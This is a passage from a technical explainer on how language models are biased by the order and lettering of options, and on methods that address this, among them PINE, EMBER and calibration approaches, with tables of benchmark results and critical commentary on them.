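Fine-tuning could help models handle the unfamiliar inputs. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) trains models on prompts in the Set-Based Prompting format, using a loss that separates the scores of right and wrong answers by a margin. It reports significantly higher accuracy than Set-Based Prompting without training, and better results than training with the standard loss. The training doesn't affect the guarantee of order independence, which comes from the mask and the position numbers, not the weights.

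### PINE

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, take the opposite approach to the mask. Their method, PINE, lets the texts being compared all draw on one another. Within each text, tokens still draw only on earlier tokens, because word order matters there.

The model also needs position numbers that don't depend on the input order. For each text, PINE measures how strongly the text's queries match the keys of the other texts before the position encoding is added. It then puts that text last and the best-matching text nearest to it. If text 1 matches text 2 better than it matches text 3, the order for text 1 is 3, 2, 1, while the order for text 2 may be different. PINE repeats this in every layer and attention head. Since the matches don't depend on the input order, neither does the output.

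Wang and colleagues tested PINE on RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two responses. The table gives accuracy on the reasoning questions.

| Model | Better response first | Better response second | Average of the two | Shuffled | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |
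| Qwen1.5-110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |

PINE's reported gain of 8.1 points for Llama-3-8B is relative to the shuffled order. A random mix of the two placements should score about halfway between them, but both Llama models scored lower in the shuffled test than with either placement. Compared with the average of the two placements, PINE gains only 0.2 points for Llama-3-8B and 3.5 for Llama-3-70B, while the two larger Qwen models still gain about 5 to 6 points.

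Allowing attention between the texts seems to work better than blocking it. An older method blocks it and gives the texts the same position numbers, as Set-Based Prompting does. With Llama-3-8B, that method scored 56.5% on these questions, compared with 73.4% for PINE. To choose the better of two responses, a model has to compare them, which may be harder if it has processed each one separately.

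PINE's main drawback is that it is slow. It took about twice as long as ordinary processing for two responses and about eight times as long for questions with 20 documents, although the team had not optimized the code. With Llama-3-70B, PINE was on average 1.2 points more accurate than ordinary processing with 10 documents and 2.0 points less accurate with 20.

Wang and colleagues did not test PINE on lettered four-option questions. If each block contained a letter and its text, such as "A. heat", PINE would give the same output if the blocks were reordered. But its choice could change if "heat" were relabeled B, so a preference for the letter A could still affect the answer.

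### EMBER: one fixed order for each question

Jiao and colleagues leave the model's processing unchanged and control the order of its input. Their method, EMBER, adds a small network that puts a question's options into the same order, however they were originally arranged, before the language model processes them. The method then translates the model's answer letter back into an option.

Another aim is to choose an order that helps the model. On MMLU, Llama-2-7B's accuracy was 22.1 points lower than normal when a question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly in every ordering. Accuracy was 8.1 points higher than normal when one correct ordering was enough, so choosing the best ordering for every question could add at most that much.

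For four options, the network calculates a feature for each of the 24 possible orderings. It starts from

$$\lambda D(\text{first}, \text{last}) + \lambda^2 D(\text{second}, \text{third})$$

where $D$ compares two options and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the outer pair more weight. After further processing, it picks the ordering with the highest score. The number of orderings grows quickly, from 24 with four options to over 3.6 million with ten.

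Jiao and colleagues train this 2.36-million-parameter network on questions with known answers. An extra training term keeps the scores apart, because a tie could make the choice depend on the input order. Without it, Llama-2-7B had an accuracy of 39.1% on MMLU but answered only 12.9% of questions correctly in every ordering.

The table gives accuracy on ARC, with the share of questions answered correctly in every ordering in brackets.

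| Method | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 43.3% (10.4%) | 54.4% (34.0%) | 63.1% (42.8%) |
| UniBias | 45.9% (31.3%) | 55.0% (39.4%) | 63.8% (54.0%) |
| PriDe | 46.4% (38.2%) | 55.3% (47.9%) | 64.1% (57.1%) |
| EMBER | 47.8% (47.7%) | 57.4% (57.4%) | 64.8% (64.8%) |

EMBER almost closes the gap between the two measures, as expected from its design. More surprisingly, PriDe raised the share of questions that Llama-2-7B always answered correctly by 27.8 percentage points, but Ok and colleagues found that it produced no average change in the flip rate across 41 models. Llama-2-7B's letter preference may be unusually consistent across questions, so that a single correction can remove it.

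EMBER also raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on MMLU by 6.4 points, out of a possible 8.1 if both figures come from the same questions. It did this partly by moving correct options to letters where Llama is more accurate. The network can do that only if it has some information about which option is correct, so part of the gain may come from the network's training on exam questions. Training a similar network to answer the questions directly would show how much of the gain comes from that training.

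### The theorem on calibration

Jiao and colleagues also present a theorem about PriDe and an older calibration method. They call a model permutation equivariant if each option keeps its probability when the options move. With $O$ for the options, $p$ for a reordering and $f(Q,O)$ for the probabilities, the condition is

$$f(Q, pO) = p\,f(Q, O)$$

According to the theorem, neither dividing a model's probabilities by a fixed letter preference nor applying the older method's fixed adjustment can make the model meet this condition if it doesn't already.

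This claim is too strong if the corrected probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. In the earlier BBC example, the model preferred the letter A by 2:1 and the year 1922 by 3:2. Dividing by the letter preference and rescaling gives 1917 a probability of 0.4 and 1922 0.6 in both orderings, so the corrected model meets the condition. Without rescaling, 1917 gets 0.29 in one ordering and 0.25 in the other.

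A weaker claim does hold: as the other rows of that example showed, a fixed correction can't guarantee the same answer in every ordering.

### Sorting the options alphabetically

Sorting the options alphabetically could give the same consistency as EMBER without any training. The model would then receive the same prompt whatever the original order of the options, so with first-token readout its choice would never change.

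But it would still have its letter preference. Sorted alphabetically, the radiator question's options are electrical, heat, light and solar. A model that always answers A would choose "electrical" every time, with a flip rate of zero. The bias would still show in how often the model chose each letter, or in how accurate it was when the correct answer was at each letter.

A consistent answer under EMBER therefore doesn't show that the model has become less biased. Jiao and colleagues' main results don't include alphabetical sorting, which would separate the benefit of a well-chosen order from the benefit of any fixed order.

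A fixed order can also make the bias less fair. If a hiring system sorted candidates by name and its model favored the first résumé, the same people would have an advantage every time. Random ordering would make individual decisions less consistent but spread that advantage over all candidates.
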